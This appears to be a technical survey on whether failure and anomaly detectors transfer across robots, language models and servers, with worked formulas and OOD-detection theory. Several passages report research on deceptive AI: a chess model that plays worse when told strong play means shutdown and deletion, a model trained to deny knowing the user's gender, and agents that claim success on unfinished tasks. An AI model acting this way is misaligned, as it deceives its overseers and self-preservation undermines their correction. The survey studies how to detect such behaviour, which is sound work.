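# Can a general-purpose detector of impending failure transfer across domains?

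## The question and the terms it uses

A failure detector monitors a process and outputs a score for how likely the process is to have failed or to fail in the future. Engineers have built them for robots, language models and computer servers, usually training a separate detector for each setting on recordings of successes and failures there. A detector transfers if it remains accurate enough to be useful in a setting its training data did not cover. The practical question of whether detectors transfer leads to the more basic question of whether impending failures have something in common that a machine could learn, or are unrelated things that people group under one name after the fact.

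Transfer matters because people tend to have the least data on the failures they most want to catch. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) points out that producing robot failures on purpose endangers the robot and its surroundings. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) similarly argues that researchers studying deceptive AI lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest.

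One case that a general detector would have to cover comes from *SAFE* (2025), which introduced a detector of the same name for vision-language-action models (VLAs). A VLA is a robot policy (a rule for choosing actions) that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. In one rollout (a recorded attempt at a task from start to end), the robot works normally for a while and then drops a pot.

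The other case is a chess question. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that picks the move leading to mate when told that it plays chess at a high level. If the model is told instead that playing too well means shutdown and deletion, it picks a worse move from the same position and stands by it when asked to reconsider.

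To predict both the dropped pot and the bad chess move, a single detector would need something it could measure just before each one. Both systems are neural networks, so both have internal numbers to read. Perhaps both outputs are uncertain, or both inputs are unfamiliar. But the dropped pot is a slip, whereas the bad chess move is exactly the output that the prompt pushed towards. It is not obvious that the two have anything in common except that a human observer would disapprove of both.

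### Four targets

The question is difficult partly because "going wrong" can mean at least four things a detector might look for. A failure is a missed goal. An anomaly is an unusual input. Harm means that someone gets hurt or a rule gets broken. Deception here means knowingly making a false statement. The four often occur together, so they are easy to confuse, but each can occur alone.

When a robot closes its gripper slightly to one side of a cup, the only problem is that it has failed at its task. The scene is familiar, nobody is hurt and nobody has asserted anything. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Tri-Info* that sub-millimetre differences can decide whether a grasp succeeds or fails, even when the approach looks identical.

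An anomaly can occur without failure, as when a robot meets an unfamiliar scene and handles it. To account for this, Römer and colleagues built a detector that raises an alarm only when unfamiliar observations coincide with high uncertainty in the robot's own actions.

For harm without deception, take another question from the material of Hopkins and colleagues. A user wants to get into the boss's email without permission and asks which method cracks passwords quickly. A correct, honest answer to that familiar question meets the user's goal and is harmful. The model in fact gave an answer that contradicted what it says when asked neutrally, so the deceptive output was arguably the safer one. (It also shows that failure depends on whose goal one measures. The developer, who wanted a refusal, would count the helpful answer as a failure.)

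Deception without the other three is easiest to find in the laboratory. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained a model to treat its user as female and to deny doing so. The model uses feminine forms in French translations, and its written reasoning mentions the user's gender. When asked directly, it says it has no information about this. It was trained to answer this way, the question is ordinary, and the answer hurts nobody.

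Deception is the hardest of the four to label, because the label depends on what the system believes. A model may say something false about an event by mistake, because its training data ends before the event. Smith and colleagues also distinguish reflexive from strategic deception. A stick insect misleads predators without planning to, while a poker player bluffs to influence an opponent's beliefs. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may be closer to the insect, so a detector that catches every bluff could still miss it.

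Hopkins and colleagues tested belief by asking each question neutrally and again under pressure, then checking whether the two answers contradicted each other. They passed the candidates to a prompted judge, a general model that is asked whether something is a lie but has not been trained for that task. About a quarter of the labels changed.

How much the merging matters depends on how the detector is used. Cooney and colleagues note that a lie detector that actually responds to general misbehaviour could still help an auditor find problems. But it could not support a confident statement about what a model believes.

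### Detecting and predicting

A failure predictor is a failure detector that must give its score before the failure occurs. If a robot is about to drop a pot, a predictor must raise the alarm while the pot is still in the gripper and can be saved, whereas a detector may raise it when the pot hits the floor. Much published work addresses detection, which is easier. For example, Sentinel, the robot monitor described in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), looks for erratic actions and stalled progress, and aims to catch failures as they occur, not to predict them.

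Prediction is harder partly because the current state may not determine the outcome. Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) argue in *ReAP* that from the same state, one action can lead to recovery and another to further trouble. Their monitor scores the current camera view. A second network then estimates how the monitor's internal summary of that view will change if the robot carries out its proposed actions, and the same scoring layer scores the estimate. For one VLA on ten simulated tasks, adding this step moved the average first alarm in failed rollouts from 45% of the way through to 33%, counting a missed failure as 100%.

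An alarm can come even earlier with language models. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) take a model that has read a question but not started its answer, and predict whether the answer will be correct.

Robot data make the two jobs hard to separate, because the labels usually apply to a whole rollout rather than to the moment it went wrong. *SAFE* pushes the score up at every step of a failed rollout, including the early steps before anything has gone wrong. Liu and colleagues use a target that rises steadily from 0 at the start of a failed rollout to 1 at its end. An early alarm may therefore mean that the detector has picked up signs of a coming failure, or that it has learned which tasks the robot tends to fail.

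### What a detector reads and how to score it

A neural network's activations are the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open language model, has 4,096 of them at each of 32 layers for every word or piece of a word. A probe is a small classifier, often linear, trained on activations while the network stays unchanged.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues use about the simplest probe there is. They record the activations at the end of each question, let the model answer, and sort the recordings by whether the answer was right. They average each group and subtract the "wrong" average from the "right" one. The result, w, is a direction: the line in activation space along which the probe separates the two classes. With m as the midpoint between the averages and h as the activations for a new question,

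score = (h − m) · w / |w|

Suppose there are only two activations instead of thousands, and they average (3, 1) for right answers and (1, 1) for wrong ones. Then w is (2, 0) and m is (2, 1). A new question at (2.5, 4) scores 0.5, slightly on the "right" side. Its large second number makes no difference because the second entry of w is 0. A failure detector would flip the sign of the score so that higher values indicate a wrong answer.

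Researchers grade such scores by AUROC, the chance that a random failure scores higher than a random success. For example, a detector might give four failed rollouts scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and six successful ones scores of 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.25, 0.2 and 0.1. The failure scores higher in 20 of the 24 possible pairs of a failure and a success, so the AUROC is 20/24, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

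Balanced accuracy needs a threshold, the score above which the detector raises an alarm. At a threshold of 0.55, the detector catches three of four failures (0.75) and raises no alarm on five of six successes (0.83). Balanced accuracy is the average of the two, 0.79. Plain accuracy is misleadingly high for a detector that never raises an alarm. Such a detector would be right in six of ten cases here, and in 95 of 100 if only five were failures, but its balanced accuracy would be 0.5 in both.

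The two measures can diverge in a new setting. If every score halves, the order is unchanged and the AUROC is still 0.83. But no score reaches the 0.55 threshold, so no alarm sounds and balanced accuracy falls to 0.5. Hopkins and colleagues report AUROC because it separates the quality of the ranking from the choice of threshold, though an operator needs both a good ranking and a suitable threshold.

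An AUROC below 0.5 means the ranking is reversed. One could invert the score, but detecting the reversal requires labelled examples from the new setting.

### Four kinds of transfer

Data are in-distribution if they come from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. The term OOD doesn't specify what has changed, which could be the task (another object to move, another type of question), the environment (another kitchen, or a real kitchen instead of a simulated one), the model being observed, or the whole field, as when a detector trained on robots is applied to a chatbot.

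Success with one kind of change is weak evidence of success with others. *SAFE* was built for new tasks and does well on them. When Yang and colleagues gave it a new robot policy in the same simulated benchmark, its balanced accuracy fell to 0.50, no better than guessing, while their detector scored 0.90. In a new environment, SAFE scored 0.60 and their detector 0.70. When policy and environment changed together, SAFE could not run because the new policy's list of activations had a different length. Their detector scored 0.82, higher than with the environment change alone, so the number of changes is a poor guide to how hard a transfer will be.

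Models in the same family are not necessarily similar either. *ActMap* (2026) tested a detector that reads a language model's activations as the model generates text. When trained on either the 8-billion or the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, the detector performed near chance on the other, although the one trained on the larger version worked well on that version. The information was present in both models, but the decision boundary learned from one did not fit the other.

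This mismatch is normal when the field changes. A robot's activations and a chatbot's have no common coordinates, so any shared signal would have to be computable for both, such as how spread out the possible outputs are.

Zero-shot use means no further training and no examples from the new setting. Yang and colleagues' detector needs no labelled failures from the new robot, but it does fit a compression step to the new robot's data, so it is not zero-shot by this definition.

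### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but not elsewhere. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, measured how much one possible shortcut, prompt length, contributed to a probe's performance. The probe used a small language model's activations to predict, before the model wrote any code, whether the code would pass its tests. It reached an AUROC of 0.881 over 444 programming tasks, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone. After Di Cicco removed the linear effect of length from every activation, the probe still reached 0.842, so length explains little of the result. The check does not cover other shortcuts.

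A shortcut that works in one domain can give reversed predictions in another. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes to separate true from false statements of the form "The city of Paris is in France", then tested them on sentences containing "not". In the early layers the AUROC fell to nearly 0, meaning the probes almost always scored false statements above true ones. A natural reading is that these probes had learned whether the city and country belong together, which matches truth only when the sentence has no "not". Probes from the middle layers worked well on both forms.

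The shortcut a detector has learned also affects the kinds of transfer in which it stays accurate. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied AI agents that report success on tasks they have not completed. Its detector remained accurate on agents running unseen models (mean AUROC 0.856) but lost accuracy in new subject areas, because it relied on each area's vocabulary, names and tool formats.

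### Three claims

The strong claim is that all fields share one learnable signal of impending failure. Yang and colleagues use information theory to argue for something close to this. They reason that a closed-loop agent, "animal or machine", can succeed only if its observations inform its actions and its actions affect what it observes next. An agent that is failing should then freeze or become erratic, or its actions should stop following from one another or stop responding to the world.

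If coupling is necessary for success, then broken coupling predicts failure. The weak point is that many failures could leave the coupling intact. The chess model, for example, responds closely to its prompt and sticks to its answer, so it might look healthy by these measures even if it is failing.

A detector trained in one field would support the strong claim if it scored well above 0.5 zero-shot in another and beat crude baselines such as the length of the run. Even then, its signal might carry little information. *Understanding Online Failure Prediction in Linux Through Complementary Multi-View Explainability* (2026) found that failure detection carried over to new server workloads after some recalibration on healthy data. Certain signs of stress, such as frequent switching between processes, recurred across types of failure but did not identify the type. When a type was missing from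 the training data, the system diagnosed 0 of 42 cases correctly. This is unsurprising, since the classifier had no label for the missing type, but it suggests that a universal alarm might alert an operator to a problem without showing where it is.

The moderate claim is that signals are shared within a family of systems. Smith and colleagues state that a detector generalises only if some consistent mechanism is at work whenever the behaviour occurs. For example, interrogators can exploit stress because it often accompanies lying, but a program that looked up stored answers in a table would offer no comparable signal. *SAFE* gives some support to the moderate claim, finding that failed rollouts from different tasks fall into one "failure zone" of a policy's activations.

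Good zero-shot scores on new tasks and environments, falling towards 0.5 at the edge of the family, would support the moderate claim. Poor transfer between two particular datasets would not refute it. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found pairs of datasets where a probe trained on one did badly on the other, in one case with a reversed ranking (AUROC about 0.28). Yet a single probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one. They conclude that general and narrow directions coexist, and that training on a single dataset can miss the general one. However, the joint probe may be several narrow directions added together. Leaving one kind of data out of the joint training and testing the probe on it would settle this.

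The sceptical claim is that detectors learn features specific to their training set. It predicts that they will score very well on data like that set, and transfer best to data that share surface features with it, such as wording or format. Hopkins and colleagues interpret their own failed transfers between types of lie this way, and suspect that harm classifiers have the same limit. But bad labels can produce the same pattern. Cooney and colleagues warn that a model trained to state a falsehood may have come to believe it, in which case a lie detector is correct not to flag the statement. The sceptical claim is strongest when the labels are sound and a detector trained on many varied settings still fails to transfer.

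## What a predictor of failure has to know

One way to judge whether detectors can transfer is to ask what a perfect one would compute. A real detector must carry every fact used in that computation into a new setting or work it out again there.

### The ideal predictor

Let s be the state, a full description of the situation at one moment, and let the failure set F contain every state that counts as failure. For a robot holding a pot, F contains every state in which the pot is on the floor. The policy π(a | s) gives the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, and the dynamics P(s′ | s, a) give the probability that this action leads to state s′.

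The ideal predictor outputs h_k(s), the probability that an agent starting from s enters F within k steps. If s is already in F, h_k(s) is 1. Outside F, h_0(s) is 0 because no steps remain, and for larger k

h_k(s) = Σ_a π(a | s) Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) h_(k−1)(s′)

The risk from the current state is the average risk from the possible next states, with one step fewer to go, weighted by the probability that the policy chooses each action and that the action leads to each state.

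Suppose an agent stands one step from a ledge, and F means going over it. Each move takes the agent either over the edge or one step back. A cautious policy goes over with probability 0.1 and a careless one with probability 0.9, so these are their values of h_1. A detector that sees only a photograph of the scene must give both policies the same score, which will be off by at least 0.4 for one of them.

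The policy matters even more when the agent is further from the edge. From two steps away, with two moves left, the agent falls only if it moves towards the edge both times. The risk is 0.01 for the cautious agent and 0.81 for the careless one, so the ratio between them has grown from 9 to 81. An early warning therefore depends more on the policy than a late one does.

The risk also depends on the dynamics. If the ground is icy and half of all attempts to step back end in a slide over the edge, the cautious agent's risk from one step away rises from 0.1 to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55.

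If there were a swimming pool below the ledge and the goal were to step off, failure would mean still standing on the ledge after the next move. Without the ice, the cautious agent would then have a 0.9 risk of failure and the careless one 0.1. A detector trained before this change would rank the two agents in the wrong order, even though both behave as they did before.

So a detector needs to be given the dynamics, the policy and the definition of failure, or to infer them. Otherwise it has to rely on a proxy, a measurable sign that happens to accompany failure in both the old setting and the new one. The strong claim, that all fields share one signal of impending failure, means that a single proxy works in every field. The formula allows for such a proxy but gives no reason to expect one, because changing the goal can turn any given behaviour from a failure into a success.

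### Can a detector infer the rest from context?

One reply is that a detector can monitor a system for a while before making a prediction, just as a passenger can often tell a careless driver from a careful one within a few minutes.

This reply works for the policy. Suppose a detector starts with equal probabilities that the agent is the cautious one or the careless one, then observes two steps, both away from the edge. The cautious agent does this with probability 0.81 and the careless one with probability 0.01, so the odds are 81 to 1 that the agent is cautious. When the agent next stands beside the ledge, the detector estimates the risk at 0.11, close to the cautious agent's true risk of 0.1. But this estimate requires that the detector start with the set of possible policies and that the agent behave near the ledge as it did elsewhere.

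A detector can sometimes infer the dynamics as well. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) presents a safety filter, a program that checks a robot's proposed actions and replaces the dangerous ones. The filter uses a world model, a network that predicts what the robot will observe after an action, and compares each prediction with the actual observation. If the gap grows, the filter computes a wider range of possible next states and rates the action by the worst of them.

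In a simulated test, a car entered a slippery zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. Three earlier designs steered too late and hit an obstacle. The new filter avoided it because the prediction error rose when the car entered the zone. This worked because the car reached the slippery zone before the obstacle. If the first sign of changed dynamics is the failure itself, the filter has no earlier error to learn from.

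The definition of failure is the hardest of the three to infer. An agent that keeps walking towards the edge may be careless or may intend to dive, and a detector can't tell which from its movement alone. A detector that assumed agents intend whatever they do would treat every fall as a dive and never report a failure. As with the question about cracking passwords, what counts as failure also depends on whose goal is used. The detector needs some other evidence of what people want, such as a written instruction.

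### Fear models and blocked actions

Much of the early evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli et al., 2018; first posted in 2016) addresses a problem that arises once an agent learns to avoid a catastrophe. Examples of the catastrophe disappear from the recent training data, and the agent can drift back to the behaviour that caused it.

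A second network, the fear model, learned to tell dangerous states from safe ones. After each catastrophe, the program labelled the last few states before it as dangerous and the earlier ones as safe. The agent lost reward for entering states to which the fear model gave a high fear score.

The fear score is a rough estimate of h_k, with k set by how many states get the "dangerous" label. It is rough partly because the examples come from whatever policies the agent had at the time. Also, half of the examples in each training batch were dangerous states, which probably pushes the scores above the true probabilities.

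The choice of k, the number of states labelled before each failure, mattered. In Cart-Pole, a task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, Lipton and colleagues first labelled only a few states before each fall. In the bad runs, the fear score rose only in the last five moves, too late to save the pole. They then labelled the 20 states before each fall.

They also proved that the fear penalty reduces the agent's reward only slightly if the best policy rarely goes near danger. A task whose best route runs along a ledge would not meet that condition. Each fear model was used only in the game it was trained on, so the experiments did not test transfer.

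In a later version of the idea, the agent does not have to experience the catastrophe itself. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) gave an agent a few image sequences of danger to memorise. Changing the threshold for the fear response produced a range of avoidance that they compare to anxiety disorders. They tested the agent in only one simulated environment.

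*Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (Kenton, Filos and colleagues, 2019) tested transfer to new environments, using 5×5 gridworlds with one goal square and one lava square each. Agents that were perfect on the training layouts still walked into lava on new ones, even after training on 1,000 layouts.

Kenton and colleagues then added a classifier that estimates whether a proposed action will be catastrophic. If the estimate is above a threshold, the agent has to try its next-best action, and the episode ends if no action passes. The classifier reduced catastrophes in unseen layouts. But with more than 100 training layouts, agents using it reached the goal less often than agents without it. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the classifier blocked safe moves.

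The gridworlds are an easy case for transfer because movement works the same way in every layout and lava is always bad. The catastrophe also comes exactly one step after the dangerous action, so a classifier that receives the proposed action can predict the outcome from the dynamics and the position of the lava, without information about the policy.

In the platform game CoinRun, an agent can make a bad jump and land in lava several steps later, and nothing it does in mid-air can prevent this. Kenton and colleagues trained five agents separately on the same levels, but letting them vote on each action barely reduced catastrophes in new levels.

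The five agents' estimates of future reward were more useful as a warning. A score combining their average estimate with their disagreement predicted catastrophes much better one step ahead than ten. Including disagreement helped most for one-step predictions by agents trained on only ten levels, and less with longer windows or more training levels.

The good one-step result may have little practical value, because an agent one step from the lava is often already in the air. Ten steps earlier, it may not have jumped yet, and whether it will jump depends on the policy. The same dependence on the policy caused the difference between 0.01 and 0.81 in the ledge example.

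### Safety critics on new tasks

A safety critic extends the blocking classifier to delayed danger. The one in Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, estimates the chance of eventual failure if the agent takes action a in state s. It uses nearly the same recursion as h_k, but instead of a fixed number of steps it has a discount factor γ, a number below 1 that gives distant failures less weight. If s is a failure, Q(s, a) is 1. Otherwise

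Q(s, a) = γ × the average of Q(s′, a′)

where the average runs over the possible next states s′ and the policy's next actions a′. With γ at 0.9, a certain failure three steps away scores 0.9³, or 0.73.

This average depends on the policy, so Srinivasan and colleagues had to decide which policy's risk the critic should measure. If the data include the random policies from early in training, a safe action can look dangerous because an unsafe one tends to follow it. The researchers therefore trained the critic on policies that it was already restricting to low-risk actions.

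They trained each critic where failures were tolerable and then used it while the agent learned a harder task. A simulated four-legged robot went from walking at 0.3 metres per second to walking at 0.4. It fell about 5% of the time while learning, roughly a third as often as a robot without the critic. The method also worked when the new environment had more friction under the robot's feet. When a robotic hand had to rotate a cube, the critic reduced drops but made the agent worse at the task.

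Srinivasan and colleagues also prove a safety guarantee, but it assumes that the critic is accurate and that its training data cover every state and action that comes up in the new task. Most of the difficulty of transfer lies in meeting those conditions.

*Safer Reinforcement Learning through Transferable Instinct Networks* (2021) describes a hazard-avoiding module reused across tasks. The researchers trained it to correct the unsafe actions of an agent that had already learned to reach a goal, then reused it on two other tasks. The agents with the module earned about as much reward as those without it and consistently avoided hazards while learning.

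Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, built a model that uses experience from many policies to estimate how many steps remain before the agent reaches an unsafe state. They trained it on a button-pressing task and moved it to a goal-reaching task, after making the state descriptions the same length. They report that the safety information transferred well and that the model was a good starting point for further training on the new task.

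These studies support the moderate claim for transfer across tasks. A critic stays useful on a new task when the agent's body and the main hazards stay the same. None of the studies tested a critic on a new kind of failure.

### Filters that drop the policy

Many recent safety filters avoid the need to know the policy by asking a different question. They use Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory that asks whether any policy could still avoid failure from the current state. Let l(s) be a safety margin that is negative inside F and positive outside it. The value of a state is

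V(s) = min( l(s), max_a V(s′) )

where s′ is the state that action a leads to. A negative V means that the agent will fail even if it acts as well as possible from now on.

Beside the ledge (without the ice), the cautious and careless agents have the same positive V, because either could step back. The filter intervenes only when an agent proposes to step over the edge, so it can protect a policy it has never encountered, or even a human operating the robot by remote control. But V does not predict what the agent will do, so it can't be used to tell beforehand that the careless agent has a 90% chance of proposing the fatal step.

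The filter still needs the dynamics and the definition of failure. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) learned both from data, using a world model for the dynamics and a classifier of failed states for F. The filter can then guard against failures that are hard to write as equations, such as spilling the contents of a bag.

A filter of this kind can fail because world models compress camera images into a short list of numbers, and the compression may discard the information that the failure depends on. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, tested this with a ball in a maze and 600 pairs of scenes. The scenes in each pair differed only in the position of a block, so the same push was safe in one and caused a collision in the other.

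A filter that used the world model's numbers as input classified both scenes in every pair the same way. The block was visible in the images, but that information was missing from the numbers. When Mootz and colleagues gave the filter a separate image encoder trained only on safety labels, the filter classified both scenes correctly in 86% of pairs. At about the same rate of missed hazards, it rejected 16% of safe actions, compared with 30% for the original filter.

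The original filter let through only 1.8% of all hazards, which met its target of about 2%, but this overall rate hid the fact that it let through 15% of the hazards caused by the block. The results come from a single maze, but they suggest a difficult trade-off for general detectors. A representation learned for another purpose may lack the information that a particular failure depends on, and training a representation on that failure makes it specific to that failure.

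### Telling the filter what counts as failure

If a filter can't infer the definition of failure, a user can supply it. In *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025), the user shows the filter an image of the outcome to avoid. A robot arm sweeping a table can then treat the same area as forbidden in one run and as the target in the next, much as falling became the goal in the pool example.

In a simulated driving task, the filter identified unsafe states with a balanced accuracy of 0.942 across 50 different failure images, slightly below the 0.965 of a filter trained for one fixed failure region. However, the network that compares the current scene with the failure image was trained on position labels, so "failure" here always means that something is in the wrong place. Agrawal and colleagues also leave open whether the method works for failure images unlike those in the world model's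 training data.

Words are a more flexible way to specify a failure than images. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, trained one filter to follow instructions such as "avoid the milk box". To check that the filter did not simply avoid everything, they steered a robot arm first towards the object named in the instruction and then towards one the arm was allowed to touch.

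| Task and objects | Hit the forbidden object | Touched the permitted object |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a block, objects seen in training | 26% | 74% |
| Moving a block, unseen objects | 52% | 60% |
| Wiping a table, objects seen in training | 38% | 56% |
| Wiping a table, unseen objects | 56% | 70% |

In the block-moving task, the gap between permitted and forbidden contact shrank from 48 percentage points to 8, so the filter had lost most of its ability to identify which object the instruction referred to. In the wiping task, the gap shrank only from 18 points to 14, but the filter prevented less contact of both kinds. New colours caused less trouble: when stacking three blocks in a set order, the robot picked the right ones in 82% of trials with unseen colours, about the same as before. Tabbara and colleagues note that the filter remains limited to the types of rule it trained on, such as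 avoiding an object.

The study also tested whether a prompted judge could decide what counts as failure. Eleven vision-language models received images from a single moment and a written rule. The best model caught 56.4% of violations and passed 95.2% of the safe scenes. The task may explain part of the shortfall, because an object counted as disturbed if it had moved from its starting position, and images from one moment may not show where it started.

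### Uncertainty as a stand-in for unknown hazards

Sometimes nobody can list the hazards in advance, so a predictor has to rely on a proxy. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, use the world model's uncertainty, because world models can make absurd predictions outside their training data. In one example, a simulated car enters a failure region missing from the data, and the world model predicts that it will jump back to safety.

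Seo and colleagues train several networks to predict the next state and measure how much their predictions disagree. Their filter treats strong disagreement as a failure to avoid, alongside the known failures. In one driving test, the filter separated safe from unsafe states with a balanced accuracy of 0.94, even though the training data contained only drives that never entered the failure region.

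Another test of the filter used a simulated robot arm pulling the middle block out of a stack of three. The arm failed in 41% of attempts without a filter, 30% with a filter that covered only known failures, and 20% with the new one. But the new filter intervened much more often than the known-failures filter, 38% against 7%, and 8% of attempts ran out of time instead of 1%.

The driving result is a best case for this proxy, because the region missing from the training data was also the dangerous one. But when Cao and Bansal included this filter in their comparison, its networks disagreed little anywhere on the map, even in the slippery zone. The networks all made similar wrong predictions about how far the car would travel, and the car hit the obstacle.

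## Detecting what is unfamiliar or abnormal

Seo and colleagues measured disagreement between networks, which is one form of an older method that raises an alarm when an input is unlike the training data. The method is appealing as a universal warning because it needs no examples of failure. An engineer can record normal operation, which is usually easy, and treat large departures from it as suspicious, whether the system is a pump, a robot or an image classifier.

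A program can predict failure by detecting unfamiliar inputs only if it can recognise them without having seen examples, and if they are the inputs on which systems fail. Both conditions hold less often than one might expect.

### How the scores work

Most of the research uses image classifiers. A classifier turns an image into a list of features (the activations of its second-to-last layer) and then turns the features into one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits z into probabilities:

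p(class k) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The simplest novelty score is the largest of these probabilities, where a low value suggests an unfamiliar input. If a cat–dog classifier gives an image logits of 4 for cat and 1 for dog, the top probability is 0.95. If it gives a second image logits of 2 and 1.5, the top probability is 0.62, so the second image would count as less familiar.

Training a classifier to tell cats from dogs does not ensure that it will give a photograph of an airplane a low top probability. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that the classifier learns only what separates cats from dogs, and an airplane may share some of those features. They tested 14 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with thresholds that let 95% of familiar images pass. On average, over 60%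 of the unfamiliar images passed too. Conversely, familiar photographs showing several objects got low confidence scores because more than one label would have been right, and the scores separated them from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

Distance scores ignore the class probabilities and compare an image's features with those of the training images. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far the features x lie from the mean μ_c of each class, relative to the normal spread Σ, and keeps the smallest result:

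d(x) = min_c (x − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ_c)

Suppose the training images have a standard deviation of 2 along one feature and 0.5 along another. An image 2 units from the nearest mean scores (2/2)² = 1 if the shift is along the first feature and (2/0.5)² = 16 if it is along the second. A nearest-neighbour score is simpler because it is just the distance to the closest training examples.

Both distances depend on which features the classifier learned. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether the Mahalanobis distance would pick out dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, close to guessing, because training didn't require the classifier to learn the difference between a dog and a cat.

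Larger classifiers learn more features, but most of these are irrelevant to any particular kind of novelty. When Li and colleagues kept only the most useful features, the AUROC rose by more than 0.10 on average, though they needed the unfamiliar images to identify those features. The features that worked best for one collection of unfamiliar images also made the detector worse at spotting other collections, so even among photographs, the best features for detecting novelty depend on what is new.

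A third approach trains a generative model on normal data to estimate the density p(x), roughly how probable each input is, and flags the improbable ones. A more accurate density does not always detect novelty better, as a small example from Li and colleagues shows. Normal readings follow a bell curve centred on 0 and novel readings follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The correct density for normal readings falls off equally on both sides of 0, so readings of −1.5 and 1.5 are equally suspicious, and the AUROC is 0.86. A badly wrong model with its peak far to the left assigns lower probability to higher readings across the whole range, which raises the AUROC to 0.92, the best possible.

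The worse model of normality detects novelty better here. Detection depends on how much more probable a reading is under the novel source than under the normal one, and the normal data contain no information about the novel source. Li and colleagues also found that detection steadily improved as they deliberately degraded a density model of ImageNet features.

The usual fixes help only partly. Disagreement between networks shrinks as they get more normal data, though novel inputs remain just as possible. Adding a class for "anything else" works when its examples resemble the novel inputs that come later. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else". It put bottles and cans in the extra class but often didn't put hamsters and mice there. Training a classifier to be unsure about a large set of outliers improved detection on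 most benchmarks but cut accuracy on distorted images of familiar things by over 10%.

### What the theory rules out

These could be faults of particular scores, or the problem itself could be unsolvable without further information. Fang, Li and colleagues study the second possibility in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024). In their setup, an algorithm receives samples only from a normal source and must produce a rule that classifies later inputs as normal or novel. A "world" pairs one normal source with one novel source. Detection is learnable over a set of worlds if a single algorithm gets arbitrarily close to the best available rule in each world as the training data grow.

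Over the set of all worlds, Fang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do this, leaving aside trivial cases. The obstacle is overlap, meaning inputs that either source could produce. They show that learning requires the following to hold for every share α of novel inputs:

lowest error on the mixture = (1 − α) × lowest error on normal inputs + α × lowest error on novel inputs

A rule that passes everything makes no errors on normal inputs, and a rule that flags everything makes none on novel inputs, so the right-hand side can be 0. But if the two sources were identical and α were one half, any rule would be wrong half the time. The best compromise also depends on α, which cannot be determined from the training data.

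Fang and colleagues prove that even without overlap, detection can remain unlearnable when the set of candidate rules has limited flexibility and the rules can classify infinitely many inputs as normal. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, allow every possible rule and reach the same conclusion.

For example, suppose a machine gives whole-number readings and the training data contain only 1, 2 and 4. The readings 1 to 4 might all be normal, with 3 not yet seen, or 3 might be the first sign of a fault. The training data are the same in both cases, so any detector gives the same answer about 3 in both and is wrong in one.

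If only six readings were possible, collecting more data would solve the problem, because every normal reading would eventually appear. But if there were 200 possible readings, 100 of them normal and equally common, a detector that had seen 50 different normal readings would still have 150 it had never seen. Of these, 50 would be normal and 100 would indicate faults, and the detector would have no way to tell them apart. Flagging all 150 would reject half of normal operation, while passing them all would miss every fault.

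Garov and Chaudhuri's no-free-lunch theorem generalises this. If arbitrarily large sets of points can be divided into normal and novel in every possible way, and the frequencies of the points can vary freely, then no fixed amount of training data is enough in every case.

It helps to know something about where novel inputs can lie. If every novel reading is more than 1.5 away from every normal one, then 3 can't be novel, because it is only 1 away from the normal reading 2. A reading of 8 could be novel, so a cautious detector flags it. This amounts to a nearest-neighbour score with a threshold set by the assumption. If the engineer knows instead that normal readings form an unbroken range, 3 is normal because it lies between 2 and 4, while 5 could be normal or novel.

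Garov and Chaudhuri work out which assumptions are sufficient. A convex region has no dents or holes. The table's rows on convexity apply to inputs described by two or more numbers.

| Known in advance | Learnable with enough data | Learnable with an amount of data fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Normal and novel inputs do not overlap | No | No |
| They are separated by more than a known distance | Yes | If the size of the normal region is also limited |
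| No overlap, and the density of one source changes smoothly, within known limits | Yes | If the size of the normal region is also limited |
| No overlap, and the normal region is convex | No | No |
| No overlap, a convex normal region, and normal inputs not concentrated on its edge | Yes | No |

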